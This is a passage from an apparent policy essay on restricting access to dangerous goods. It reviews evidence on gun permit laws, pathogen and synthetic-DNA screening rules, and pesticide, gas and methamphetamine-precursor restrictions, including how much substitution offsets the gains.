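Missouri made the opposite change, repealing its permit law in 2007. The same 2020 study found 47% more gun homicides than in a synthetic Missouri modeled from other states. *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History* (Hasegawa, Webster and Small, 2019) found a much smaller increase with a different method. A nationwide event, such as a recession, might hit violent states harder than peaceful ones and distort a simple comparison. The paper therefore compared Missouri separately with a group of states that had lower gun homicide rates and a group that had higher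 ones. If the effect of such an event steadily rises or falls with a state's level of violence, the true effect of the repeal should lie between the two results. The two comparisons showed increases of 17% and 27%, or 0.9 to 1.3 extra deaths per 100,000 people a year. In a state of six million, that is 54 to 78 deaths a year.

The higher estimate may include other causes, such as the rise in killings around St Louis after the unrest in Ferguson in 2014. Still, gun homicide fell when one state adopted permits and rose when another dropped them, and both changes would have to be coincidences if permits had no effect. But two states are a small sample. *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studied firearm deaths among people aged 15 to 24 and found the expected fall in Connecticut, but mixed results in Maryland, which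 adopted a licensing law, and Michigan, which repealed one. Even in Missouri, the rise in gun homicide was less consistent across age groups than the rise in gun suicide.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) covers a wider sample of 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Laws requiring a permit for every gun were associated with an 18.3% lower rate of gun homicide, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 32%. Homicide by other means did not clearly change, as one would expect if the permits were responsible. Laws that only extended the point-of-sale check to all sales, including private ones, made no detectable difference. Siegel suggests that dealing with the police in person deters some buyers, and that permit officials search state records that a federal check can miss. Siegel also acknowledges that some of the association could arise because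 states adopt permits when gun homicide is already low or falling.

Wider point-of-sale checks may have failed partly because people ignored them. Degli Esposti and colleagues report that the number of checks did not measurably rise in Washington or Colorado after both states required them for private sales. Opponents in Washington held a rally called "I will not comply", and many law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the rule. Guns from other states also weaken strict laws. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States* notes that guns used in crime in strict states often come from states with looser laws.

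The research organization RAND has graded this literature for a decade. Its grades run from "inconclusive" through "limited" and "moderate" to "supportive" and describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. For the fifth edition of its review, RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies and said it had become more confident that permit laws may reduce homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the grade for this finding is still only "limited", while background checks at dealers rate "moderate" for reducing gun homicides. RAND also finds moderate evidence that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides, which is hard to reconcile with Siegel's result. The previous edition found limited evidence that licensing may reduce mass shootings, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence.

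Permit laws probably reduce killings by closer to 20% than 40%. That would be an excellent result for a rule that still lets most applicants buy a gun.

### Australia after Port Arthur

Australia tightened its rules on weapons and on buyers at the same time. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996, the federal and state governments agreed to ban most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and bought back about 650,000 guns. They also required every owner to register their weapons and show a genuine reason for having them. Hunting, farming and target shooting count as genuine reasons, but self-defence does not.

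Supporters of Australia's gun laws point out that the country had 13 mass shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and no more until 2018, when a man shot six members of his family. Sceptics replied that New Zealand also went more than a decade without a mass shooting after 1997, although it had kept many semi-automatic rifles legal. That comparison became much weaker in 2019, when a licensed gun owner killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch with semi-automatic weapons.

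The effect on ordinary homicide is less clear. Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996, and deaths by other methods also fell quickly afterwards, so some researchers concluded that they could not attribute the decline in gun deaths to the reform. The only study of Australia in Degli Esposti and colleagues' review compared the country with a weighted mix drawn from 28 others between 1967 and 2007. It found a significant reduction in homicide but no change in road deaths, which the reform should not have affected.

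In December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father had a gun licence and six registered firearms, even though Australia's licensing is far stricter than anything in the United States. The federal government responded with plans for another gun buyback and tighter checks on licence holders.

### A quiet top tier and a deadly open one

America's upper tier has a very good record. The usual count is two murders with lawfully registered machine guns since 1934, one of them by a police officer. There is no official tally, so the true number could be somewhat higher. Americans commit about 20,000 gun homicides a year with about 400 million guns, or roughly one a year for every 20,000 guns. At that rate, 175,000 machine guns would be used in about nine homicides a year, or some 350 since the registry closed.

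Registration isn't the only reason registered machine guns are rarely used in crimes. Few robbers would spend $30,000 on one when a pistol costs a few hundred dollars, and people willing to send the government their fingerprints are already a law-abiding group. Silencers are a better test of registration because they are much cheaper and Americans have registered millions of them. A senior ATF official wrote in 2017 that criminals very rarely used them. If that remains true now that most buyers no longer have to register, registration probably prevented little crime, but if crime with silencers rises, it prevented more than its critics thought.

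People also get around the tier by illegally converting ordinary pistols to fire automatically. ATF counted 5,454 conversion devices recovered between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years. The tier's boundary also depends partly on legal wording. The Las Vegas gunman used bump stocks, accessories that let a semi-automatic rifle fire nearly as fast as a machine gun. The government reclassified them as machine guns, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they did not meet the Act's definition, which depends on how the trigger works rather than the rate of fire.

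Guns killed 48,204 people in the United States in 2022 (Cornell, Roberts and colleagues, 2025, *State Gun Laws and Firearm-Related Homicides and Suicides, 2017-2022*). Suicides usually make up more than half of American gun deaths, and nearly all the killings involve ordinary guns. So tight control of the most powerful weapons can prevent their misuse without reducing most of the harm from guns.

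### Harm that a society can live with

Many countries would find 48,000 deaths a year intolerable. Americans put up with them partly because of the constitutional right, and partly because tens of millions of owners value their guns for hunting, sport or protection. It also matters that the harm comes in small pieces. Even the worst American mass shooting by one person killed 60 people. A gunman has to be within range of the victims, and sooner or later runs out of ammunition or meets the police. A stolen or wrongly sold gun adds to the toll but can't threaten the country. (Files for printing guns at home weaken this kind of containment, though each printed gun still fires one bullet at a time.)

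Suppose instead that ten million people owned some product and that a single misuse killed 10,000. Two misuses a year, or one for every five million owners, would kill as many people as all gun homicides in the United States. No background check is anywhere near accurate enough to prevent misuse that rare. A permit law that cut misuse by 18%, in line with Siegel's estimate, would be a success for pistols but close to useless for this product. If ten owners a year would otherwise attack, the law would stop about two of them, and the other eight would kill 80,000 people.

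Lawmakers can also learn from the results of gun laws. A state can try permits, count deaths for a decade and then revise the law. Connecticut adopted a permit requirement, and Missouri repealed one. Even so, RAND rates the evidence on permits as limited, although there are some 20,000 homicides a year to study. If a technology's misuse might kill thousands of people once in twenty years, a government would have almost no data before the first disaster and would have to set the conditions of access without knowing whether they worked.

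## Registered laboratories and screened orders: pathogens and synthetic DNA

Governments already regulate pathogens, whose misuse could be rare but very deadly. One person releasing a contagious microbe could in principle kill far more people than one person with a gun. Because microbes multiply, a thief needs only a trace. Scientists can also now make some viruses from published information, without a sample of the virus.

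### Who may handle what

Most microbes are in the open tier. School suppliers sell harmless bacteria for classroom experiments, and hobbyists grow them in community laboratories.

Biosafety levels set the precautions for handling microbes. At level 1, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, staff work at an ordinary bench and wash their hands. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella. Level 3 covers serious infections that spread through the air, such as tuberculosis, and requires controlled airflow. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets. Like Britain's 1875 gunpowder rules, the levels guard against accidents by regulating rooms and handling, and nobody has to show good intentions to work at a higher level.

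Rules on who may have a microbe apply to a much shorter list, the select agents. These are fewer than 70 pathogens and toxins that the US health or agriculture secretary has designated as a severe threat. A laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it holds any of them, except small amounts of some toxins. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records, and repeats the check at least every three years. The program must approve each transfer in advance, and both laboratories keep a record of it.

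Since 2012, the most dangerous agents, including the anthrax and plague bacteria and the Ebola virus, have been in a stricter category called Tier 1. Anyone who holds them must also assess whether each worker is reliable, keep watching for warning signs, and add physical barriers. Only about 230 organizations are registered for select agents of any kind, so the rules don't affect the great majority of biologists.

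### Plague by mail

In May 1995, just over two weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, an Ohio laboratory worker named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit that supplies microbes to researchers. Harris, who had ties to white supremacists, misrepresented who the order was for, and the collection shipped it. When Harris then telephoned to complain about slow delivery, an employee began to doubt that he had a proper laboratory and raised the alarm. Police found the vials unopened in Harris's car.

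Possessing plague bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to base their case on the false statements in Harris's order. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and got probation. The supplier had relied on the customer's own account when it checked the order. GAO exploited the same weakness in 2022 when it used forged licences to order radioactive material.

The 1996 antiterrorism act regulated pathogens more strictly than fertilizer, on which it only commissioned research. From 1997, laboratories that sent or received a listed agent had to register and document the transfer. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register. The government therefore had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium when somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001, killing five people and making 17 others ill. That October, Congress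 barred several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, from possessing listed agents. In 2002 it required every laboratory that possessed them to register, and added the FBI checks.

Those checks targeted outsiders like Harris. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

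If the FBI was right, no check on buyers could have prevented the attack, because the attacker had worked lawfully with anthrax for years. Ivins helped the investigators analyse samples, and kept working at the laboratory for years after the new checks began. As with gun buyers, those checks miss anyone with a clean record, and they have rejected fewer than one applicant in a hundred. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later read Ivins's medical files and said that his history should have ruled out access to anthrax, and that the Army had failed to follow it up. Tier 1's reliability assessments are meant to catch such cases, but they depend on colleagues and doctors reporting concerns, and they can't reveal an intention that someone keeps private.

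Counting stock is a weaker safeguard for pathogens than for radioactive sources, because a worker could take a trace from a vial and grow more without changing the count. Registered laboratories have also lost control of agents by mistake. In 2015 the Army discovered that its Dugway site in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax samples that it believed were dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received them, though nobody fell ill.

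### When the sequence is public

Restricting access to stored pathogens protects the public as long as anyone who wants a pathogen has to get it from someone who has it. In 2002 a team at Stony Brook, New York, showed that this was no longer always true by making live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and commercially available DNA. The result changed the policy debate, although the RAND history *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that it did not surprise specialists, since scientists had known the principle for about 20 years.

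Smallpox, the most serious case, officially survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, but researchers published the virus's genome in the 1990s. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make or acquire the virus without authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law also covered any virus sharing more than 85% of its sequence. That arguably included the virus used in smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies feared that filling a routine order might be a serious crime. In 2006 a government advisory board recommended repealing the law.

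News emerged in 2017 that a Canadian team had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Many experts had thought viruses in this family were too large and awkward to make that way. Horsepox itself wasn't on any control list.

Nobody can withdraw a published genome, so control has moved to the companies that turn sequences into DNA. A biologist types or uploads a sequence on a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Washington think tank IFP, describes an assessment of more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising. The guide comes from staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so it isn't neutral, but its main reason for focusing on DNA orders is persuasive. An order shows who is buying and, fairly often, what the product could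 do, whereas a sack of ammonium nitrate looks the same whether the buyer is a farmer or a bomber.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers first check the sequence, using software that compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The software looks at both the DNA and the proteins it would produce. Most orders raise no concern. When one does, a human expert usually has to judge whether the match matters, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. Some newer software compares encrypted orders with an encrypted list, so customers' designs stay secret and nobody can search the list for ideas.

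The supplier also confirms every customer's identity. If an order contains a "sequence of concern", the supplier asks for more information, such as evidence of a real institution and a plausible research purpose. If doubts remain, it can refuse the order and contact the FBI. Suppliers usually keep the records for eight years, a period that Epstein and colleagues trace to the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession of biological agents.

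Good software for checking sequences is free, so the main expense is the staff who check customers. In one study cited by IFP, checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, at similar or better accuracy. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so the human check would add about 7% to 20% to the price of a first order, and the assisted one less than 2%. Suppliers compete on price, and one that screens carefully can lose business to one that doesn't, which is why many of the large companies have asked for a law on screening.

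Undercover tests suggest that voluntary screening has left large gaps. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to have a small, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Nearly 20 years later, IFP received a short fragment of the Ebola genome at a shared office without being asked any questions. Neither fragment was dangerous by itself, and two orders are too few to show how common such failures are. A larger study in 2025 also found poor screening at many suppliers, though its methods were disputed. IFP cites unpublished tests, carried out with industry and government, that support the same general conclusion.

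### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The US government first published screening guidance for suppliers in 2010, but screening remained voluntary for the next 14 years. Under the Biden administration's 2024 framework, researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they were screening. That could affect most of the market, because *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded organizations make up roughly three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA.

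On 5 May 2025, shortly after the requirement was due to start, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as considerably tougher. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers, so their own declarations of compliance are no longer enough. Researchers who buy from suppliers that don't meet these requirements can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

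The policy still doesn't bind anyone who works without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American human pathogen research has no federal funding. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening to the whole market, but neither has passed, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

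California's law (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026) goes further by covering every supplier that makes synthetic DNA in the state or sells it there, whoever the customer is, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The legislature tied it to the 2024 federal framework and ruled out automatic updates. Five weeks later, the White House replaced that framework. Suppliers in California may therefore have to meet two standards, one based on a public declaration and the other on NIST's tests.

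Other governments are at different stages, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe:

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, fully in force from October 2027 | Suppliers that want federally funded customers |
| California | Law signed in September 2026 | All suppliers making or selling DNA in the state |
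| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 | Nobody, though the government has called mandatory screening a priority |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers in the EU market, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Private suppliers, if it passes |

China has no national screening policy, although some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily.

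### How many suppliers screen?

IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* estimated in 2024 that members of the main industry consortium, who promise to screen orders, made up roughly 80% of the industry. Yet the 2026 guide treats screening by 80% of companies as a goal for 2030. These figures can both be right if the members are mostly large firms, with a larger share of sales than of companies. For security, the number of companies that screen matters more than their sales, because an attacker can choose a small company that doesn't.

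There are about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, of which 25% are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. Laws covering every American and European supplier would therefore reach only 36% of suppliers, and adding China would bring the total to 69%. In IFP's model of an attacker who can try again after a refusal, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only when coverage exceeds 50% to 60%. Import rules could also help. Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly influence about half of the world's orders because foreign companies want American customers, and IFP knows of a German supplier that improved its screening for this reason.

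IFP argues that incomplete coverage can still deter people if they can't tell which companies screen. It compares this with hidden tracking devices in cars, which reduced theft in American cities even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. But funding rules make secrecy difficult because universities have to know which suppliers qualify, and California requires suppliers to post their declarations online. A public list does much less harm once the law requires every supplier to screen.

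### What the lists miss and what the checks cost

Both select agent rules and order screening start from lists of known dangers. Regulators could hardly have listed the virus that causes Covid-19 before it appeared, and the natural virus has never become a select agent. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that engineered biological systems increasingly fall outside categories based on organisms or sequences, and that oversight should depend on what a system does and where people will use it. This is better in principle, but a National Academies study concluded in 2010 that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would cause disease. Prediction has improved since, but a supplier still needs a rule it can apply to thousands of orders a day. Screening software will also have to keep pace with AI tools that can design unfamiliar sequences.

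People can also obtain dangerous pathogens without synthetic DNA, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the November policy. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Other sceptics have long argued that laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle than access to DNA.

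The harm to research is easier to see than the benefits. In 2010 a team at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law. The field had grown, and the rules had not driven collaboration into a few large centres. But after the law, the field published between a half and a fifth as many papers per million dollars of funding. Some of that drop may have come from the surge in biodefence funding after 2001, since fields often spend money less efficiently when they suddenly receive much more of it. Security rules probably also account for some of the drop, because laboratories have to pay for guards, paperwork and inspections before doing any experiments.

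Unclear rules add to the burden. In August 2026, even some scientists who want tighter regulation criticised a separate US policy on risky pathogen research, because they feared its vague wording would make it unclear what the government would fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). DNA screening should burden most researchers less, because their orders are never flagged. IFP favours a credential that researchers could obtain once and show to every supplier, and to AI companies that ask biologists to prove their identity.

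A British analysis that IFP cites found that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics. That figure depends on guesses about how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would stop one. No one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. But the checks cost little compared with the harm they are meant to prevent, so even a small reduction in the risk would justify them.

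### The remaining physical step

When information spreads freely, control depends on the remaining physical step. For pathogens, that step is increasingly DNA synthesis, which is why screening DNA orders also appears in proposals for limiting the damage from open-weight AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) calls DNA synthesis controls and export controls the main regulatory safeguards left against making harmful agents from scratch.

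Benchtop synthesizers, however, make DNA inside the user's own laboratory, so there may be no supplier to screen the order. The November policy therefore requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized. Manufacturers can build this lock into new machines much more easily than they can add it later. But many synthesizers without one are already in use, as Gronvall points out, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back.

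## Does restricting the means reduce the harm?

Biological attacks are too rare to show how well controls work, but suicide is common enough to study. About 700,000 people die by suicide each year, and several governments have taken a widely used means off the market on a known date, so researchers can compare deaths before and after. Their studies are the strongest evidence on whether restricting a dangerous good reduces harm. But many suicidal people are in a brief crisis, while a bomber may plan for months, so restrictions that prevent suicides may not prevent attacks.

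### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, at 47 per 100,000 people a year. Pesticides accounted for about four fifths of these suicides. Most farms were small, and families kept the chemicals at home. In 1995 the government banned the pesticides that the World Health Organization rates as most hazardous, and in 1998 it banned another common insecticide. Between 2008 and 2011 it phased out three more pesticides, which had caused about three quarters of the pesticide deaths in a large hospital study. Farmers could still buy other pesticides.

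Sri Lanka's suicide rate has fallen by about 70% since 1995. Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka*, cite an estimate that 93,000 lives were saved, mainly by pesticide regulation. The estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the bans, and such a high rate might have fallen somewhat anyway.

*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) tested the 2008–2011 bans more carefully. The study fitted a trend to police figures for 2001 to 2010, extended it to 2015, and compared it with the actual deaths. Between 2011 and 2015 the rate of pesticide suicide halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods rose slightly, from 9.9 to 10.1. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted (uncertainty range 574 to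 1,389).

The slight rise in deaths by other methods probably understates substitution. Those deaths had been falling, so in 2015 there were 394 more of them than expected. (The paper's text gives 645, but 394 appears in its results table and fits the total better.) Across all methods, 495 fewer people died than the trend predicted. Substitution may therefore have cancelled 40% to 50% of the gain, but the remaining gain was still large.

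The study had no comparison country. Unemployment was falling, health care was improving, and Sri Lanka's civil war ended in 2009, midway through the phase-out. Knipe and colleagues think gradual improvements can't explain such an abrupt change, but they also warn against relying on one country's figures.

Hospital records are better evidence that the bans themselves mattered. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) examined 79,780 cases of self-poisoning at ten hospitals between 2002 and 2019. The share of pesticide patients who died fell from 10.9% before the bans to 3.9% afterwards. Peace or a better economy might lead fewer people to harm themselves, but neither would make a poisoning so much less deadly. Some patients had switched to medicines and household chemicals, which are less often fatal. *Trends of poisoning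 types in Sri Lanka* (2025), which uses hospital admissions from 2004 to 2019, also reports lower fatality, but no sign of a switch to other kinds of poisoning.

From 2015, the government restricted four much less toxic pesticides, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Pesticide poisonings at the same hospitals did not become less common, and the death rate among these patients roughly doubled, possibly because some people took something more toxic instead. Weerasinghe and colleagues found a similar shift in the death records of one farming district. Among pesticide suicides where the product was identified, two replacement insecticides accounted for 44% in 2011 and 68% in 2016.

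The targeted bans seem to have done farmers little harm. Our World in Data's *Bans on highly toxic pesticides could be an effective way* (2025) shows no sudden drop in Sri Lankan rice yields after any of them. Yields collapsed after the government stopped imports of all synthetic fertilizers and pesticides in 2021, a policy it abandoned after seven months. In *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh*, Chowdhury, Dewan and colleagues (2017) likewise found no harm to farm output. Some replacements cost more or take training to use, but the harm was largely separable from the benefit, because farmers could control most pests with products less dangerous to people.

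### Results in other countries

Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, reviewed nine studies from Asia published since 2017. Pesticide suicides fell in all nine. Only five looked at suicide by every method, which fell in four of them. The review also discusses the earlier research on Sri Lanka and Bangladesh:

| Place | Change in pesticide suicides | Change in all suicides |
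|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 1996–2014 | −65% | −25% |
| China, 2006–2018 | −61% | −45% |
| Sri Lanka, 2011–2015 | −50% | −21% |
| Kerala (India), to 2015 | −48% | +3% |
| Taiwan, 2020, against the expected number | −44% | −7% |
| India as a whole, from 2011 | −37% | −10% |

The right-hand column matters more but is less reliable. The Bangladeshi total may include deaths other than suicide, because *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (2021) describes it as a fall in "unnatural deaths". In Taiwan, pesticides had accounted for only about 12% of suicides, so a 44% cut in those deaths would lower the total by about 5%. At least part of the 7% fall must have had another cause. In Chinese cities, pesticide suicide was already declining before the bans. The evidence is more convincing for rural China, where the rate had been rising and then began to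 fall.

South Korea restricted its most dangerous pesticides in 2011 and 2012, mainly for reasons other than preventing suicide. In *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the results until 2023. Pesticide suicides fell from an average of 244 a month to 81. Allowing for a decline that had already begun, they estimate that the ban prevented 10,846 pesticide suicides, with an uncertainty range from 567 extra deaths to 29,715 prevented. A version of the model that used only data from before the ban gave a similar estimate, with a range that started just above zero.

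Average monthly suicides by all methods, however, were 1,120 before the ban and 1,121 after it. Kim and colleagues see no evidence of substitution, because the main rise in another method began in 2008, three years before the ban. The ban could still have added to that rise later. Total suicides might have risen without the ban, so the flat average can't show whether the ban saved lives overall.

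### Britain's gas supply

Britain removed a common means of suicide without intending to. In the early 1960s, the gas used for heating and cooking in British homes came mostly from coal and was poisonous. The industry moved to cleaner ways of making gas and then to natural gas from the North Sea, mainly because they were cheaper. In England and Wales, suicides by gas fell from 2,368 in 1963 to 23 in 1975, and total suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693.

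Suicides by all other methods rose by 324 over the same period. If they would otherwise have stayed level, people switching methods offset only about a seventh of the reduction. Doctors were also getting better at treating overdoses, which probably contributed to the decline, but suicide was rising in most other European countries at the time.

Britain did better than most countries that made the change. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 earlier reviews, reports that gas suicides fell in all 13 countries with usable figures. Suicide by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. The overview rates 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality, but gives Rubbo and colleagues' pesticide review its top rating.

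For regulators, the gas change was close to ideal. It worked by making the product safer for everyone, so households could cook and heat as before without applying for anything or proving who they were. American officials had hoped to make fertilizer safer in the same way, using additives, in the 1990s.

### Why it works for people in crisis

The usual explanation is partly that a suicidal crisis can be short. In interviews cited by Our World in Data, 85% of Sri Lankans who had survived self-poisoning said they had chosen the method because it was available. When the most dangerous product is not in the house, some people do not attempt suicide, and others use something they are more likely to survive. Rubbo and colleagues put the share of survivors who later die by suicide at less than 5%, and lower still in poorer countries.

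A ban can therefore save lives even if just as many people harm themselves. In the Sri Lankan hospitals, deaths per case fell far more than pesticides' share of poisonings did. The benefit also depends on what people use instead, so the later restrictions on milder products may have done harm.

### Bans and sales restrictions

Most of these successes came from bans, which left nobody with lawful access to the product. A sales restriction that lets trained farmers buy what the public can't is closer to tiered access, but the evidence that such restrictions reduce harm is much weaker.

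The 2017 review that Rubbo and colleagues updated covered 27 studies in 16 countries. Pesticide suicides fell after national bans on commonly used products in five of the six countries studied, all but Greece, and total suicides fell in three. Four of seven studies found that pesticide suicides fell after sales were limited to people who needed a pesticide for work. Only two studies of these limits looked at total suicides. One, in Denmark, found a decrease, but suicides by other methods had declined there too. None of the studies of these limits was of high quality.

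That leaves the effect of sales restrictions unclear, but it doesn't show that they fail. Governments mostly introduced occupational licensing between 1960 and 1975 and bans from 1984 onwards, so the licensing studies probably had cruder data. There is also good reason to expect bans to work better in farming regions. Licensing stops people who have no use for a pesticide from buying it, but in a village of smallholders nearly every household has a use for one. The farmer buys it lawfully and takes it home, where anyone in the family can reach it without the seller being able to detect the diversion.

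Attempts to control access to pesticides within villages have had little clear success. The pesticide industry promotes safer storage, according to the University of Bristol's *Highly hazardous pesticides*. Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues tested this approach by giving lockable containers to households in half of 180 Sri Lankan villages, but pesticide self-poisoning did not fall (*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, 2017).

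A later trial in Gujarat, India, called SPIRIT, offered farmers in 54 villages pesticide lockers in a managed central store. The villages also got a school programme and training for health workers. Over the following year, 44 people died by suicide in these villages and 66 in the 62 comparison villages. After adjustment, the suicide rate was 43% lower, though the trial couldn't quite rule out chance. Suicide attempts were no less common. Because the villages received all three measures, the trial can't isolate the effect of the lockers. Eddleston and Weerasinghe (2026) call for closer scrutiny in *The results of the SPIRIT trial's pesticide intervention need more critical analysis*.

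Quantity limits have a slightly better record. In 1998 Britain reduced the pack size of a common painkiller. Steeg and colleagues report that hospital admissions for poisoning with it fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies, but the evidence on deaths is mixed. Anyone could still buy more at another shop, though a person in crisis might not go to one.

### People with time to plan

A drug producer or a terrorist group can wait, spend money, and try again. The best measurements of how such groups respond to restrictions come from American controls on methamphetamine, whose makers relied on an ingredient in ordinary cold medicines.

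In May 1995, federal agents shut down two suppliers that had probably provided more than half of the precursors used by illegal methamphetamine laboratories in the United States. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that in California the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and hospital admissions were close to theirs within eighteen. Few drug enforcement operations have had such a large measured effect, yet producers found new supplies in little more than a year.

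Many states had already restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine when Congress put them behind the counter nationwide in 2006. The federal law required identification and a logbook, and limited how much each customer could buy. This was close to a pure form of tiered access, since people with colds could still buy the medicine. Police and other agencies recorded about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 the number had risen to more than 15,000, because producers had moved to smaller operations and recruited people to make many lawful purchases.

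Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg later compared states that had introduced their rules at different times. The rules reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, which meant fewer fires and contaminated homes. The larger aim was to reduce use of the drug, but the rules had no detectable effect on that, as traffickers could bring the drug in from Mexico.

The Provisional IRA similarly found ways around a 1972 ban in Northern Ireland on fertilizer with a high ammonium nitrate content. In the 1990s, its enormous fertilizer bombs wrecked parts of London and Manchester. The ban didn't stop a well-organized group from making large bombs, though the extra work may have delayed attacks or given the police more chances to discover them.

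President Karzai of Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer in January 2010, but the ban did not apply to the factories in Pakistan that made much of the insurgents' supply, and neither government fully controlled the border. Military counts of homemade bombs rose from about 15,000 in 2010 to more than 16,000 in 2011, and American officials later reported that bomb-makers were moving to another industrial chemical. The war was intensifying, so the count might have risen faster without the ban.

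Attackers can also change the type of attack. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors, which American airports introduced in 1973, reduced hijackings but led to more kidnappings, sieges and assassinations. The United States and Cuba also agreed that year to prosecute or return hijackers, which makes the effect of the detectors harder to isolate. Enders and Sandler also found that stronger embassy defences reduced sieges but increased assassinations over the long run. Such changes can still be an improvement, because an assassination usually endangers fewer people than a hijacking.

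### When substitution cancels the gain

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on what the people it stops do instead. Suppose 100 people each plan an attack with a means that kills ten people on average, counting failed attacks. Without a restriction, they kill 1,000 people. If a restriction keeps 60 of them from getting the means, the other 40 still kill 400, and the total also includes anyone the 60 kill by other means.

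| What the 60 do next (invented numbers) | Total deaths | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 48 give up, and 12 use a means that kills 2 on average | 424 | −58% |
| 6 give up, and 54 use a means that kills 5 | 670 | −33% |
| All 60 use a means that kills 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 6 give up, and 54 use a means that kills 12 | 1,048 | +5% |

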